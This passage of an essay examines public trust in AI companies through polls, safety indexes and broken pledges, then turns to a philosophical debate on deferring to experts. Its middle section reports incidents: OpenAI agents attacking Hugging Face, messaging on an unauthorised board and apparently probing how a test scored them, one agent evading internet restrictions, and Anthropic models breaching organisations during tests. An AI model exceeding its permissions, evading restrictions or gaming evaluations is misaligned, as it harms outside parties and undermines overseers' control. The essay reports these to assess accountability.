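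Trust was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%). People everywhere thought better of AI's technical ability than of its safety, security and effect on society. Americans also judge AI's effect on society more harshly than its effect on themselves. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% said AI was bad for society but 50% said it was good for them personally.

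People also express caution when pollsters ask directly about accuracy. AI Directory (2026) reports a March Quinnipiac poll in which 51% of Americans used AI for research, but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time, while 49% trusted it some of the time and 27% hardly ever. Some of this caution may be excessive, since someone who hardly ever believes a chatbot about spelling or unit conversions is probably rejecting many right answers.

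### Distrusting the company and using the product unchecked

People look much less cautious in how they use AI at work. Gillespie and colleagues also asked employees about their habits, in a study that covered more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School. Two in three said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The first figure doesn't distinguish people who skipped a check once from people who never check, but it suggests the careless participants in the experiments were not unusual.

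Some people who use AI are also wary of it. Two thirds of Gillespie and colleagues' respondents used AI regularly and 54% were wary of it, so at least 20% must have been both. In the United States, YouGov (2026) found in February 2026 that 63% of respondents had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all, so at least 21% had used AI despite having little or no trust in it.

These people distrust the company and don't necessarily overtrust its product. Half the employees in the survey felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. An employee may know how often a chatbot makes mistakes but paste its summary into a memo because she is short of time. If the summary is wrong, she has still overrelied on it.

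A user's opinion of an AI company matters more when she gives it information. Almost half the employees surveyed admitted to using AI against their employer's rules and to uploading sensitive information, such as customer or sales data, to public AI tools. What happens to that information depends on the developer's conduct, which users can't check by proofreading the AI's output. In Pew's survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure. People who believe this and upload the data anyway are taking a risk they know about. Telling them that AI companies are untrustworthy would probably not change what they do, because most of them already think so.

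If people overtrust anyone here, it may be themselves. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured Americans' net trust in different groups to use AI responsibly, meaning the share who trusted each group minus the share who distrusted it. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18 and news organisations −22, while respondents gave themselves +16. Three in five of Gillespie and colleagues' respondents said they could use AI effectively, although 61% had no training in it. There is reason to doubt this self-assessment, because Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of the wrong answers they saw and felt more confident than people working alone.

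### What the published scores measure

To judge whether the minority who trust AI developers trust them too much, we need independent assessments of how the developers behave. Two indexes try to provide them. The more ambitious, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies in its Summer 2026 edition. It uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control). The Institute collected public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the Institute averaged the grades.

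eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the numerical scores of the top three on a scale from 0 to 4. The table adds some of what the reviewers praised and criticised.

| Company | Overall result | Praised for | Criticised for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Detailed safety framework that commits it to outside audits | Retreat from its pause commitment |
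| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Broad testing, including by outsiders | Leaders can overrule its safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Framework now covers manipulation and internal use of models | Unclear who could halt a release against executives' wishes |
| Meta | Fourth place | Fuller account of the risks it plans for | Enforcing a non-disparagement agreement |
| Z.ai | Above F | More open than other Chinese companies | No published safety framework |
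| Alibaba Cloud | Above F | Disclosing more than its peers about misaligned behaviour | No published safety framework |
| xAI | F | Nothing listed | No evidence of a meaningful safety team |
| DeepSeek | F | Nothing listed | No published safety framework |
| Mistral | F | Nothing listed | No published safety framework; leaders play down severe risks |

No company got better than a C− for existential safety. The previous edition, which Fortune (2025) described in December, graded eight companies and gave them only Ds and Fs in that area.

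These grades are informed opinions, and the Institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. At least two of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, are prominent critics of the companies. A panel that worried less about extinction might have given higher grades, since it would presumably have put less weight on the area where every company did badly. The Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

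The results also partly reflect companies' willingness to cooperate. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report, says Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the questionnaire. Three of those four failed. Mistral told AFP the framework doesn't suit its approach. It publishes models that anyone can download and modify, so it has less control over how people use them and can't apply some safeguards that make sense for a closed service. That might excuse some low marks but not the lack of a published framework.

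*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 solely on what they disclose about their models, including the training data, the computing power used and the effects after release. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index rated 13 companies on 100 indicators, several of which were stricter than before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024.

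That fall overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers changed the criteria and scored four companies for the first time, including the two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the 2025 average would be about 45. Declines at individual companies are better evidence, though the new criteria affect them too. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31.

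Transparency affects how much trust a developer warrants. If xAI ran an excellent safety programme but told nobody about it, the public would still have no good reason to trust the company. Transparency doesn't guarantee safety, though, and IBM's transparency score of 95 doesn't make its models three times as trustworthy as Meta's.

### Promises, incidents and restraint

Neither index can be converted into a proper level of trust. A C+ is not a probability, and it can't be ranked above or below trusting Anthropic "some." Trust can be compared with the record only when the question is about something specific a company might do, because one can then check how often developers have done it.

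Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that its models need as they become more capable. Until February 2026, it included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. The third version dropped that pledge. Semafor explained in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

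A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops and its rivals continue, a less careful company may build the dangerous system anyway. Anthropic also changed its policy publicly, which is better than quietly ignoring it. But the company already had competitors when it made the pledge. The pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when stopping would hurt the company, and competition is the main reason stopping would hurt. Even if dropping the pledge was right, people now have less reason to believe the next one of this kind, from Anthropic or from the other three.

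The same four companies used to prohibit military uses of their models, and all of them gradually reversed that policy between 2024 and 2026. Anyone who chose a product because of the prohibition was relying on a rule that the company could change at will. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes more generally that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place.

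Companies' handling of accidents gives a more mixed picture. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Its monitoring had failed badly, because its agents attacked another company for three days without its knowledge. Its conduct afterwards was better. It published the technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an outside investigation, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). These measures were not enough, because another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access in September.

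Anthropic had accidents too. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The tests dated back to April. The delay reflects badly on either the company's monitoring or its candour, depending on when it learned of the breaches. It disclosed a fourth case in September.

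Trusting these two companies less than one that has reported nothing would be a mistake. A company with no disclosed breaches may have had none, failed to notice them, or kept them quiet, and outsiders usually can't tell which. If the public punishes disclosure, companies will learn to disclose less. The fair test for xAI, Meta, DeepSeek or any other company is whether it has monitoring that would detect such an accident and has committed to reporting it.

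A company can also show restraint by giving up something it wants. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision, and Reuters relayed the report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Delaying a flagship product costs money, so the decision is better evidence of good faith than a statement of principles.

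OpenAI's caution was also good business, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and the company had just been through a public scandal over agents that did. A harder test of that caution would be a model that customers loved and whose dangers fell entirely on other people.

The record supports some trust that OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually disclose serious accidents, though we know only about the ones they did disclose. It supports very little trust in any company's promise to pause unilaterally. The surveys didn't measure either kind of trust. Most Americans' low trust seems about right for promises to pause, but the 45% who have no trust in the leaders of AI companies may be too dismissive when a company reports something embarrassing about itself. Blanket distrust also ignores the considerable differences between Anthropic's record and xAI's.

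### When the company is the main witness

Nearly everything in the previous paragraphs depends on what the developers have said about themselves. They have the models, the logs and the staff who understand both, so they often know the most about their own systems, but they also profit from favourable findings. In other fields we try to separate producing evidence from judging it. For example, a drug company runs trials, but a regulator examines the data and can refuse approval.

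This conflict of interest may lead a developer to exaggerate the dangers of its products as well as minimise them, so a listener can't correct for it by assuming that every product is somewhat more dangerous than its maker says. Warnings that a model is frighteningly capable can attract investors and customers, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more than the company asking for them. Someone who hears an AI executive warn of catastrophe can't tell from the warning alone whether the executive is being candid or promoting the company.

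People who have something to lose by speaking deserve more credence. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Neither statement obviously helps Anthropic. They show that the fear is sincere, but not that it is correct, and people who join a company founded on worries about AI may have been unusually worried to begin with.

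Another approach is to compare what leaders say with what their companies do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match those companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. The reviewers also criticised safety rules that leave companies to judge their own compliance. When a threshold for dangerous capability is qualitative, such as "substantial help to an attacker", employees of the company that wants to release the model decide whether it has crossed the threshold. Measurable thresholds would help, but the company would still be testing its own model.

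Research on trust in AI has the same problem on a smaller scale, because developers employ some of the researchers. Manzini and colleagues at least argued against their main employer's interest when they called for outside assurance.

### Making trust checkable

In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The value of such standards would depend on who pays the auditors, what they can see, and what they may publish.

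The companies don't commission the two indexes, and anyone can read the results. But the assessors can see only what a company has already published or chooses to tell them, so they could not have discovered the Hugging Face attack. Four of the nine companies in the safety index did not answer its questionnaire.

METR's investigation of that attack shows what investigators can learn with better access. METR examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and reported that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. It also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scoring them. A company might leave that kind of detail out of its own account. However, METR called the investigation brief, and it took place after the damage was done.

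Outside evaluators embedded in a company could examine models earlier, both before release and while staff are using them internally. Checking internal use matters because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any customer was involved. The Future of Life Institute separately recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

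Evaluators who depend on a company for access may become reluctant to offend it. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. AI companies could avoid some of this by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose the evaluators. An evaluator would also need a contract that the company can't end because of a bad report. It would need the right to say publicly what it asked to see and did not get, so that readers can tell whether it found no problems or wasn't allowed to look.

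Voluntary accords are weaker still. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement at the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (2026), it has no legal force. President Trump called it morally binding. The accord does include xAI, which failed the safety index, and an outside auditor there could make a real difference. But four companies had already weakened their pledges to pause when those pledges became inconvenient. Three of them signed this accord, as did Google, which owns the fourth. Mistral and the three Chinese companies in the index did not sign.

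An enforceable version would need a body that could demand documents and penalise companies for refusing them, but most users would still never read an audit. A certificate on a chatbot's home page would be one more cue, useful only to people who knew what the auditor had examined, since a company could pass a cybersecurity audit and still have a chatbot that gives bad advice about herbicides. Someone who relied on the certificate would be taking the auditor's word for things she couldn't check, because the auditor is better placed to know.

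## Should a layperson replace her own judgment with an expert's?

People who take an expert's word for something often have their own opinion about it. Suppose a patient thinks her cough comes from a cold that her children brought home, but her doctor says it comes from acid reflux. Philosophers broadly agree that she should give the doctor's opinion a lot of weight, but they disagree about what should happen to her reasons for blaming the cold. According to preemptionism, the doctor's judgment should replace those reasons, while on the total evidence view she should treat it as strong evidence and weigh it together with everything else she knows.

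On either view, she should usually believe the doctor. The views differ on whether she may ever conclude from her own understanding of the medical evidence that the doctor is wrong, and on how confident she should be when her opinion agrees or conflicts with the doctor's.

### Reasons that replace other reasons

Preemptionism began as a theory of political authority. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a legitimate authority gives people reasons that displace the ones they would otherwise act on. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. One of her examples, which Lackey discusses in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, is a driver at a red light. If the driver accepts the law's authority, she stops because the law requires it. She is still aware of her hurry and the price of a ticket, but they play no part in her decision.

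Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where p is whatever the authority believes. On this view, the patient can still remember her children's colds, but she should no longer count them for or against the diagnosis.

Zagzebski's case for trusting other people starts from trust in oneself. According to Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski argues that we can't check our own faculties without using them, so we have to trust them to avoid constant mental conflict. Other people's faculties are much like ours, so consistency requires us to trust those too, and some people are better placed to judge than we are. Baril doubts the step from oneself to others. If someone trusts herself because it gives her peace of mind, Baril argues, that gives her no more reason to trust another person than if she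 trusted herself because somebody had offered her a cupcake. The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect a simpler reason for trusting doctors, that they are more often right about illness.

On Zagzebski's account, a person may treat someone else as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to get the truth by believing what the other believes than by working it out herself. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, objects that this condition is too weak. He imagines Al, who knows that he is very likely to be wrong about some question and that Sue, a second-year student, is only slightly less likely to be wrong. Adopting Sue's answer is the best Al can do, but he still isn't justified in believing it. Jäger (2022), in the handbook article *Epistemic Authority*, also requires an authority to be substantially more reliable. Someone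 who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

### The track record argument

Raz imagines an investor deciding whether to sell some shares, with an adviser who is right more often than he is. Suppose the investor first makes up his own mind and then gives the adviser's opinion extra weight. He is wrong as often as she is when he ends up following her, and more often when he still contradicts her. He can therefore match her record only by following her every time.

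Suppose an expert gets 90 of 100 yes/no questions right and a layperson gets 70. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the layperson does no worse than usual on the questions the expert gets wrong.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Layperson wrong | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose an expert answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a layperson answers 70. They disagree on 34 questions, and the expert is right on 27 of those. If the layperson always defers, she scores 90. If she sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she keeps the 63 answers that both got right and gets half of the 34 disputed ones, for a score of 80. Raz even understates his point, because she is wrong on 30% of all the questions but on 79% of those where the expert contradicts her.

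Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments on people and rats. If a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one 25%, people asked to predict the next flash tend to say green about 75% of the time, so they are right on only 62.5% of trials. Rats choose green every time and are right on 75%.

Lackey points out that following an expert every time doesn't require preemption. A person could weigh all her own reasons and find that the expert's opinion always outweighs them. Suppose that, in the example, yes and no are equally likely at the start. The expert's "yes" makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of yes, because she is right nine times as often as she is wrong. The layperson is right 70 times for every 30 mistakes, so her "no" divides those odds by 70/30, leaving them at nearly 4 to 1. She should still believe the expert. Someone who weighs the two opinions correctly therefore gives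 the same 100 answers as someone who defers, and also scores 90.

A person who weighs both opinions also knows better how sure to be. If she looked only at the expert's answer, she should be 90% confident in it every time. If she also counts her own, she should be about 95% confident in the expert's answer when the two agree and 79% confident when they disagree. This could matter a great deal to a patient who would accept an operation only if she were at least 85% sure of the diagnosis. If she deferred, she would always go ahead. If she weighed both opinions, she would ask for another doctor's opinion whenever she and the first doctor disagreed, and seven of the first doctor's ten mistakes are in those cases. The track record argument is a good argument against giving one's own opinion too much weight, but it gives no reason to prefer preempting to weighing well.

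Keren is a preemptionist, but he also rejects the argument, because it ignores the option of suspending judgment. Raz's investor must either sell or not sell, while someone deciding what to believe can leave the question open. If the layperson in the example suspends judgment on all 34 disagreements, she ends up with 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones, compared with 90 true and 10 false if she defers.

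Croce answers in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities* that this is not worthwhile if gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones matter equally. The layperson would give up 27 true beliefs to avoid 7 false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false belief is nearly four times as bad as a true one is good. A juror deciding whether to convict may well think a false belief is that bad. Croce also reports Zagzebski's own reply to Keren, which is that experts can suspend judgment too, and the layperson can do the same when they do. But an expert has no particular reason to suspend judgment on the questions that this layperson would have answered differently.

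### Trust and overconfidence

Keren bases his case for preemption on what it means to trust someone. Parents who hide cameras around the house to watch the babysitter don't really trust her, because trusting a person involves seeing her trustworthiness as a reason not to take certain precautions. He thinks that weighing all the other evidence before believing what someone tells us is a precaution of the same kind. This explains why Trevor can't complain that we failed to examine all the evidence if he said "trust me" and we did, whereas Esther can if she merely showed us some good evidence.

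Jäger replies that the argument shows at most that people who trust a speaker completely will set their own reasons aside. It leaves open whether they ought to trust anyone completely. He adds that trust comes in degrees. Parents can leave their child with a babysitter and still ask how the evening went. These replies seem sufficient, though Keren is right that someone who insists on verifying everything her doctor tells her isn't treating the doctor as an authority.

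Michael Huemer goes further than most preemptionists. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* describes Huemer's view that ordinary people shouldn't try to evaluate the evidence on disputed public issues where there are experts, and should simply believe what the experts say. When the experts disagree, Huemer thinks laypeople should suspend judgment, because it would be hubris for an untrained person to think she could settle a question that people with years of training can't.

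The best argument for such a strict rule, as Worsnip presents it, is that real people overrate their own judgment, whereas an ideal thinker could give the expert's opinion a lot of weight and her own just a little. In the 90/70 example, suppose the layperson believes she is right 95% of the time, not 70%. If she weighs the two opinions accordingly, she will side with herself in every disagreement and be right only 70% of the time. A person who knows she is prone to this would do better to follow a crude rule of always deferring.

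This is a strong practical argument, particularly for questions on which a layperson is out of her depth. In Worsnip's example, someone without the training to read climate data tries to work out from the data whether human activity is warming the planet. She has gone about it in the wrong way even if she reaches the right answer. However, the argument supports deference only where people are badly overconfident, and doesn't show that their reasons are worthless. It also applies only to questions within the expert's field. An epidemiologist can tell parents how a virus spreads, but has no special authority on how to balance the risk of infection against disruption to a child's schooling. The argument also doesn't show that everyone should always defer, since a society may need people who challenge accepted opinion.

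### How an expert's opinion might cancel a layperson's reasons

A more promising defence of preemptionism uses the idea of a defeater, a reason that cancels or weakens the support for a belief. Some defeaters count directly against the belief, while others undercut it by showing that the evidence for it isn't as good as it looked. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of Fred, who sees widgets that look red and then learns from a reliable colleague that a red light is shining on them. This gives Fred no reason to think the widgets are some other colour, but he can no longer treat their appearance as evidence that they are red.

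Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption through Undercutting Defeat* that an expert's opinion undercuts a layperson's reasons. On their account, when a patient learns what her doctor thinks, she also gets reason to believe that the doctor has evaluated the patient's own evidence better than she could.

Hexsel sets out the argument in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. Suppose the doctor is 80% confident that the cough comes from reflux, and the patient gives a little extra weight to her children's colds. Her confidence in reflux must differ from the doctor's, perhaps falling to 75%. But she has good reason to think that the doctor has already taken the colds into account and that 80% is more accurate than any figure of her own. It would be irrational for her to move from a better estimate to a worse one. Hexsel reports Lackey's reply that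 the patient could weigh the doctor's opinion so heavily that she ended up with the doctor's confidence anyway. Hexsel answers that if the colds count for anything, they must shift her confidence at least slightly.

Deference can be stated as the rule that if all you know is that the expert's confidence in p is x, then your confidence in p should also be x. Preemptionists add, and their opponents deny, that it should stay at x when you also take account of your own evidence. In a passage that Jäger quotes, Sofia Bokros defines an authority as someone whom a person judges to have higher expected accuracy about p than she would have on her own. The expert in the 90/70 example meets that definition, yet the layperson's answer still carries information that the expert's doesn't. Being an authority in Bokros's sense is therefore not enough for preemption. The expert's opinion must also already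 reflect everything useful in the layperson's evidence.

Constantin and Grundmann accept limits that follow from this. On their version of preemptionism, as Hexsel describes it, an expert's judgment cancels a layperson's evidence only if that evidence comes from the expert's field and the layperson has no reason to believe that the expert has ignored it. A patient who realises she forgot to mention a penicillin allergy may still count the allergy against a prescription for penicillin.

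### What the expert hasn't considered

A layperson may have good reasons that an expert lacks. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński about training as a pilot. Bocheński had carefully planned a long flight that passed point A at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the journey by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński eventually followed him. Jäger thinks the story suggests that Bocheński had good reasons that the instructor didn't know about. It also suggests that following him was sensible, since someone who has flown a route many times may know that a lower altitude is safe without considering a student's calculations.

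Constantin and Grundmann discuss a harder case. An astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye on a certain evening. A layperson looks up at a clear sky at the right time and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann agree that she needn't set aside what she sees, but they deny that she is overruling an authority. They argue that her eyesight is as good as the astronomer's method for settling whether the comet is visible, so that question has fallen outside the astronomer's area of authority.

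Jäger finds this odd, because it seems to mean that the astronomer also loses her authority when the layperson looks up and does see the comet. But the result isn't so strange if authority depends on the question and the time. Last week the astronomer was an authority on whether the comet would appear. Tonight anyone with good eyesight can tell whether it has, which doesn't make the astronomer's correct prediction less impressive. The real difficulty is that every exception of this kind makes preemptionism more plausible but less distinctive, because the layperson must use some of her own judgment about the subject to decide whether the expert has overlooked something and whether her own method is as good.

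### Does agreement add support?

Suppose the patient suspected reflux before her doctor diagnosed it. It seems natural for her suspicion and the doctor's opinion together to make her surer than either would alone. According to Jäger, Katherine Dormandy uses probabilities to defend this idea. Let a be the fact that the authority believes p, and let r be the layperson's own reason for believing p. Dormandy argues that if a and r are independent and neither makes the other less likely, p is more probable given both than given a alone.

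A preemptionist can object that this holds only if r still supports p once a is known, which is the point in dispute. If the doctor based her diagnosis partly on the patient's heartburn, the patient shouldn't add the heartburn to the doctor's opinion as new evidence, because that would count it twice. Jäger replies that the heartburn and the fact that the doctor based her opinion on it are two different facts, so a person can count both. But two newspaper reports based on the same witness are also different facts, and a reader who knows they share a source shouldn't treat them as two witnesses.

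Two examples that Croce discusses show where each side is right. In the first, someone thinks he sees a red cardinal in a tree, and a passing ornithologist agrees. Zagzebski says that he can see nothing about the bird that the ornithologist hasn't already noticed, so his impression adds nothing. In the second, he has lost his glasses and identifies the bird by its song. His sister, who doesn't know the song, sees a brilliant red bird with a red mask and says it is a cardinal. He has evidence that she lacks, and he would be foolish to ignore it. Croce concludes that people should let an authority's reasons replace their own if they disagree with her, or if they agree and can assume that she already has their reasons.

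The same point holds in the 90/70 example, where agreement raises confidence to 95% only because the errors are independent. Suppose instead that the same things tend to fool both people, so the layperson also gets wrong, on average, 7.5 of the 10 questions the expert gets wrong. If she still gets 70 right in total, she must agree with 75% of the expert's right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, so she should be 90% confident whether or not she agrees. Laypeople who learned what they know about medicine from doctors probably share many of their doctors' mistakes, so agreeing with a doctor should raise their confidence less than it would if the errors were independent.

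### Outrageous claims

Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski replies that the patient is more certain that this is too many pills than that the doctor is a good guide to her health, so the instruction can defeat her belief that the doctor is an authority. Lackey objects that the instruction seems outrageous only in light of what the patient already knows about pills, which she was supposed to have set aside. Advising people always to follow an authority unless they have strong evidence that the person isn't one also sounds much like advising them to weigh the evidence.

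Grundmann also thinks Zagzebski's reply fails, and he offers a different one. He argues that an expert's judgment preempts only reasons from the expert's own field, so the patient can still use logic, facts from other fields, and the opinions of other experts. Four thousand pills an hour is more than one a second, and the patient doesn't need medical training to see that this is impossible.

Grundmann also denies that a claim's seeming outrageous is in itself a good reason to reject it. For example, suppose a rope tied tightly around the equator were lengthened by 12 metres and lifted evenly off the ground. Most people would expect the gap to be close to zero, but it would be about 1.9 metres. A layperson who rejected every claim that struck her as absurd would have to reject both this result and much of physics.

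That still leaves less extreme mistakes. Suppose a doctor prescribes ten times the usual dose of a common painkiller, and the patient remembers a much lower dose from last time. Her reason for doubt is medical, so Grundmann's restriction doesn't exempt it from preemption. A preemptionist could reply that the doctor probably miswrote the dose, and that the prescription doesn't express the doctor's actual judgment.

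In a later paper, Lackey discusses "predatory experts" such as Larry Nassar, a doctor for the US gymnastics team who sexually abused at least 265 girls and young women. She argues that preemptionism would require a patient to believe an abusive doctor who tells her that what he is doing is standard procedure. Hexsel similarly replies that preemptionism requires the patient to adopt only what the doctor actually believes, and this doctor is lying. If his conduct already looks abusive before he explains it away, she has good reason to doubt his sincerity.

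Plainly, the patient may disbelieve the doctor. But in both cases her suspicion depends partly on her own idea of a normal dose or examination. If preemptionists let her use that knowledge to judge whether the doctor means what he says, it can still lead her to reject what he says, and their view differs less in practice from the total evidence view than it first appeared. Their view is easier to defend when there is a consensus among experts. As Worsnip observes, it is hard to imagine the great majority of genuine experts saying something obviously absurd, and if they did, it isn't clear that a layperson should disbelieve them.

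### Irrational communities

Lackey argues that Zagzebski's test for authority can make it rational to believe the teachings of a cult or a white supremacist group. Someone who grew up in such a group may conscientiously judge that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing its leaders than by thinking for herself, because the group has shaped the beliefs she uses to make that judgment.

Jäger notes that followers of racist leaders would have a duty to defer to them only if being an authority depends on what followers believe. If an authority must actually be better placed to know the truth, racist leaders are not authorities and their followers have no such duty. That solves the theoretical problem but doesn't help the follower, who thinks her leaders do know better. Grundmann would again let her appeal to logical errors and to disagreement from other experts. But in a closed community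 she may never hear from other experts, and a false doctrine may be logically consistent.

The total evidence view doesn't help her immediately either, because most of her evidence also came from her own group. But it lets her learn over time. Each decent person she meets from a group her leaders despise counts slightly against their teaching, and enough of these meetings may change her mind. None of them would count if she let her leaders' word replace her own experience. Lackey adds that someone who has relied entirely on an authority and then loses faith in him may have very little evidence of her own left.

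### The loss of understanding

The track record argument assumes that a layperson wants true beliefs, but sometimes she also wants to understand. Jäger has pressed this point against Zagzebski since *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). He describes a "Socratic authority" as someone who is better than the layperson at assessing evidence and arguments and can pass on some of that insight. Such an authority gives the layperson new reasons and helps her assess her old ones. In his later article, Jäger says that this authority may not know the answer herself, as Plato's Socrates often didn't. A teacher like this doesn't want her students to replace their own reasons with her conclusions.

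Croce illustrates the complaint with a cook who believes that tuna tartare should be baked for half an hour. A chef tells him that it shouldn't. If he just adopts her belief, he corrects his mistake but still doesn't know how to make the dish, which is what he wanted to learn.

Croce nevertheless thinks that preemption and understanding are compatible. He imagines a child who thinks fish breathe by surfacing once a night, when nobody can catch them. When his grandmother gives him a better explanation, the child can replace his whole theory with hers and understand fish better as a result. A preemptionist can also point out that replacing a reason doesn't mean ignoring it. A student who accepts her professor's verdict that a proof is invalid can still work through it to find the error.

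These replies work well when there is a settled answer to accept, but they are less convincing in fields such as philosophy, where there may be no authority to defer to. Hexsel accepts this for his own version of preemptionism. He doubts that most philosophers have a substantial number of true beliefs about philosophy, so he doesn't count them as experts in his sense, and he says laypeople shouldn't form philosophical opinions simply by deferring to them.

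### Experts as advisers

Lackey develops the total evidence view by arguing that we should always treat experts as advisers and never as authorities. Her model is the expert witness at a trial. The prosecution and the defence may each call one, and the jurors have to weigh both testimonies along with everything else they have heard. If an expert's word replaced all the jurors' other reasons, there would be little point in having jurors.

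An adviser must still be reliable, but she should also be able to explain her reasons, listen to the other person's concerns, and answer questions and challenges. Lackey's example is a hospital ethics consultant, who helps patients, families and doctors think through a difficult decision. If the consultant is dogmatic, they may feel bullied and ignore what she tells them even when it is true. Lackey also argues that these qualities help us choose between experts who disagree, although a clear and patient explanation can be wrong.

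Lackey considers an objection from the philosopher John Hardwig that a complete novice can't treat an expert's opinion as mere advice. Someone who knows nothing about gunshot residue, for example, can't evaluate what a forensic scientist tells her about it. Lackey replies that the novice may still have plenty of evidence that the scientist is reliable. That evidence can give the scientist's word so much weight that the novice is almost certain to accept it, even though she is still weighing it herself.

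That is a fair answer, but it means that the adviser model leads a novice to the same beliefs as preemptionism. An adviser's explanations encourage people who know a little more to form opinions about the evidence. On the track record argument, this is a disadvantage, because those opinions are less reliable than the expert's.

### Knowing when one knows better

Lackey claims that several rules would be better than always deferring. A person could follow an expert except when she is certain the expert is wrong, when she knows the expert is wrong, or when what the expert says is highly doubtful. The exception for knowledge can't lead her to reject a true claim, since nobody can know something false. But it isn't much use unless people can tell when they know something and when they only think they do.

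How accurate would she have to be? Suppose the layperson from the 90/70 example makes an exception for five of the 100 questions. She might choose the five in advance and answer them herself, whatever the expert says. We can then assume that the expert would have got 90% of them right, as usual. Or she might override the expert on five questions where the two of them disagree. The table shows her total score in each case.

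| How often she is right on the five | Answers them herself, whatever the expert says | Overrides the expert in five disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.45 | 94.9 |
| 60% | 88.5 | 91 |
| Needed to match full deference | 90% | 50% |

Overriding the expert looks much easier, because on a yes/no question she corrects one of the expert's mistakes whenever they disagree and she is right. If she is right in 60% of their disagreements, then in every five she corrects three mistakes and makes two new ones, for a net gain of one.

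The difference is misleading, though. If two people with independent errors are each right 90% of the time, each will be right in half of their disagreements. So to be right in more than half of her disagreements with the expert, the layperson has to be right more than 90% of the time on questions of that kind, and therefore better at them than the expert. Normally she is right 70% of the time, and in only 7 of 34 disagreements, or about 21%. If she overrode the expert in five typical disagreements, her score would fall to about 87.

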